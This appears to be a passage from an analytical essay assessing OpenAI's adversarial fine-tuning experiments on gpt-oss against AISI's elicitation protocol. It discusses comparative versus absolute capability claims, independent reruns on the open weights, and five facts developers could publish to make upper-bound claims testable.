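In July 2025, a few weeks before OpenAI released gpt-oss, AISI published a summary of its protocol for elicitation experiments. The protocol is a reasonable standard for careful work, though AISI wrote it for its own teams, so OpenAI had no duty to follow it.

| What the protocol asks for | The gpt-oss experiments |
|---|---|
| A suitable baseline | Yes. OpenAI tested the model before training, after anti-refusal training and after domain training. |
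| A pilot study | Yes. OpenAI tried the method on o4-mini, and early experiments exposed the weakness in protocol debugging. |
| Attention to differences between training and test material | Partly. The hacking challenges got harder from training to test, but OpenAI didn't measure how similar the biology sets were. |
| No leaks of test answers | Mostly. OpenAI blocked websites with solutions and reviewed suspicious browsing by hand in some biology tests. |
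| Negative results as well as positive ones | Yes. OpenAI reported several methods that hardly helped. |
| Detection and repair of glaring failures | Partly. OpenAI identified problems with time limits and tool output, but they remained in the final results. |
| Appropriate tools | Partly. The model had a browser or a terminal, but little specialist software. |
| Attention to attackers' skills, knowledge and computing power | Partly. OpenAI described an attacker but not its own spending. |

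The unrepaired failures are the most important shortcoming. METR recommends that evaluators count spurious failures as successes, patch them by hand, or fix the cause and rerun the test. A model that misreads a tool's output has arguably failed for a spurious reason. If Wallace and colleagues had reported how many hacking attempts failed this way, a reader could have counted them as successes to get a cautious estimate, much as OpenAI later did with Astra's refusals.

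The experiment does well by this standard, and better than most published elicitation work probably would. But a developer could satisfy every row of the table and still leave an upper-bound claim untestable. AISI's summary lists prompts, tools, repeated answers and scaffolds as techniques, but not fine-tuning, and it doesn't call for a stopping rule or a score curve. It is meant to make experiments reproducible and to help testers avoid underestimating models. Good experimental practice makes S₀ more trustworthy, but the developer still needs a separate argument to show that ε is small.

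### Comparing models instead of setting a limit

A defender of OpenAI can reply that the decision to release gpt-oss didn't depend on an absolute limit on its capabilities. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3 and with other open models, and those comparisons require weaker assumptions than an absolute limit would.

The comparison with o3 helps in part, because it lets a reader replace the unpublished threshold with the score of a model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. But the reader still has to believe that more training wouldn't have carried gpt-oss past o3, and the gaps were small. In OpenAI's final tests, gpt-oss was three points behind o3 on professional hacking challenges and, by the paper's figures, one point ahead on tacit knowledge. If one more doubling of the training could add 5 points, gpt-oss would overtake o3 on the hacking challenges too.

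The comparison with open models is much stronger. Let *R₀* be the best rival's score, and let ε and ε_R be the number of points that attackers could still add to gpt-oss and to the rival. The true difference between the models in an attacker's hands is:

(S₀ − R₀) + (ε − ε_R)

OpenAI compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with rival models it had not fine-tuned. Fine-tuning would probably have raised the rivals' scores too, so the measured difference overstates what gpt-oss added. A reader can accept this without knowing the training budget, the stopping rule or the threshold for High capability.

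The argument could still fail if gpt-oss responded unusually well to further training. An attacker might gain more by training it on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out than by further training a rival model whose training data already included that material. gpt-oss also needs little computing power for its size, since it uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token and can run on a single large GPU. Wallace and colleagues list ease of fine-tuning among the factors that test scores don't measure. These objections are reasonable, but any such advantage would have to outweigh the head start that OpenAI's training gave gpt-oss.

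The absolute claim gets harder to defend each year as methods improve, while the comparative claim gets easier to defend as rival models improve. By August 2026, the open models that *CyberFactory* used for comparison were GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7, both newer than any model OpenAI had considered. gpt-oss probably adds very little now, whatever it added in 2025. When Wallace and colleagues presented the work in 2026, they concluded that the "net new harm" was limited, which is the claim their evidence supports best.

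This doesn't help the developer of an open model that is clearly ahead of its rivals. That developer would have no equally capable model to point to, so it would need the absolute claim and the details that go with it.

### Rerunning the test on the open weights

Another reply is that the published details hardly matter because anyone can download gpt-oss and try to beat OpenAI's scores. In principle, a single run above the threshold is enough to refute an upper-bound claim. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists the opportunity for open research and testing among the advantages of open weights.

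Sixteen months after gpt-oss was released, no independent team appears to have published a version fine-tuned for dangerous biology or hacking, with scores to compare with OpenAI's. The closest academic work used other models. *CTF-Dojo* and *CyberFactory* trained versions of Qwen. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, provides software that measures how much more dangerous an open model becomes when its safeguards are removed. In tests on the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, dangerous capabilities rose substantially, and the increase was greater in larger models. gpt-oss-120b is well within that size range, so a similar test of its anti-refusal training should be feasible.

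It is harder for outsiders to repeat the domain training and compare their results with OpenAI's. OpenAI's tests of long-form answers, tacit knowledge and troubleshooting are private. ProtocolQA is public, but OpenAI rewrote it as short-answer questions and had a model grade the answers. The hacking challenges come from public competitions, but an OpenAI expert decided which of them counted as professional. If an outside team's model beat OpenAI's on a public test, that would not necessarily show that it was closer to OpenAI's High capability threshold.

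The lack of a published refutation is therefore weak evidence for OpenAI's claim. Responsible researchers may not want to publish a model trained for dangerous biology, and criminals wouldn't announce that they had one. A failed attempt would be informative only if the team had substantial resources, and failed attempts are less likely to be published.

Timing is a more basic problem. *Open Technical Problems* points out that open models "spread irreversibly". If an outsider refuted the claim a year after release, it would be too late to change the decision the claim was meant to support. An independent rerun can show whether to trust the developer's method next time, but to check the claim before release, reviewers need either early access to the model or enough detail to judge the run without repeating it.

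### The facts that would make the claim testable

The full list of useful facts about a training run is long, but a reader could test the claim with fewer. The stopping rule can go if the developer publishes the end of the score curve, because a flat curve is reassuring whatever the reason for stopping. The exact training settings can go too, since readers mainly need to know the general method, which OpenAI did describe. Five facts remain, and none of them would teach anyone biology or hacking:

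1. **The attacker's limit.** The developer should state the most that its imagined attacker could spend on compute and data together. OpenAI gave a tenfold range for compute and nothing for data.
2. **The developer's own training budget.** This means the total GPU-hours spent on fine-tuning, including abandoned runs. OpenAI gave no figure for either domain.
3. **The amount of data for the weakest skill.** OpenAI gave it for hacking, with 264 challenges, but not for protocol debugging.
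4. **The gain from the last doubling of training.** Scores halfway through the run and at the end would be enough, with margins of error, for each test on which the model fell short. OpenAI didn't report these.
5. **The threshold.** The developer should give the score that counts as dangerous on each test and the rule for combining the tests, both written down before the run. OpenAI gave expert baselines in biology, one of which it called an indicative threshold, and neither a threshold nor a human baseline in cybersecurity.
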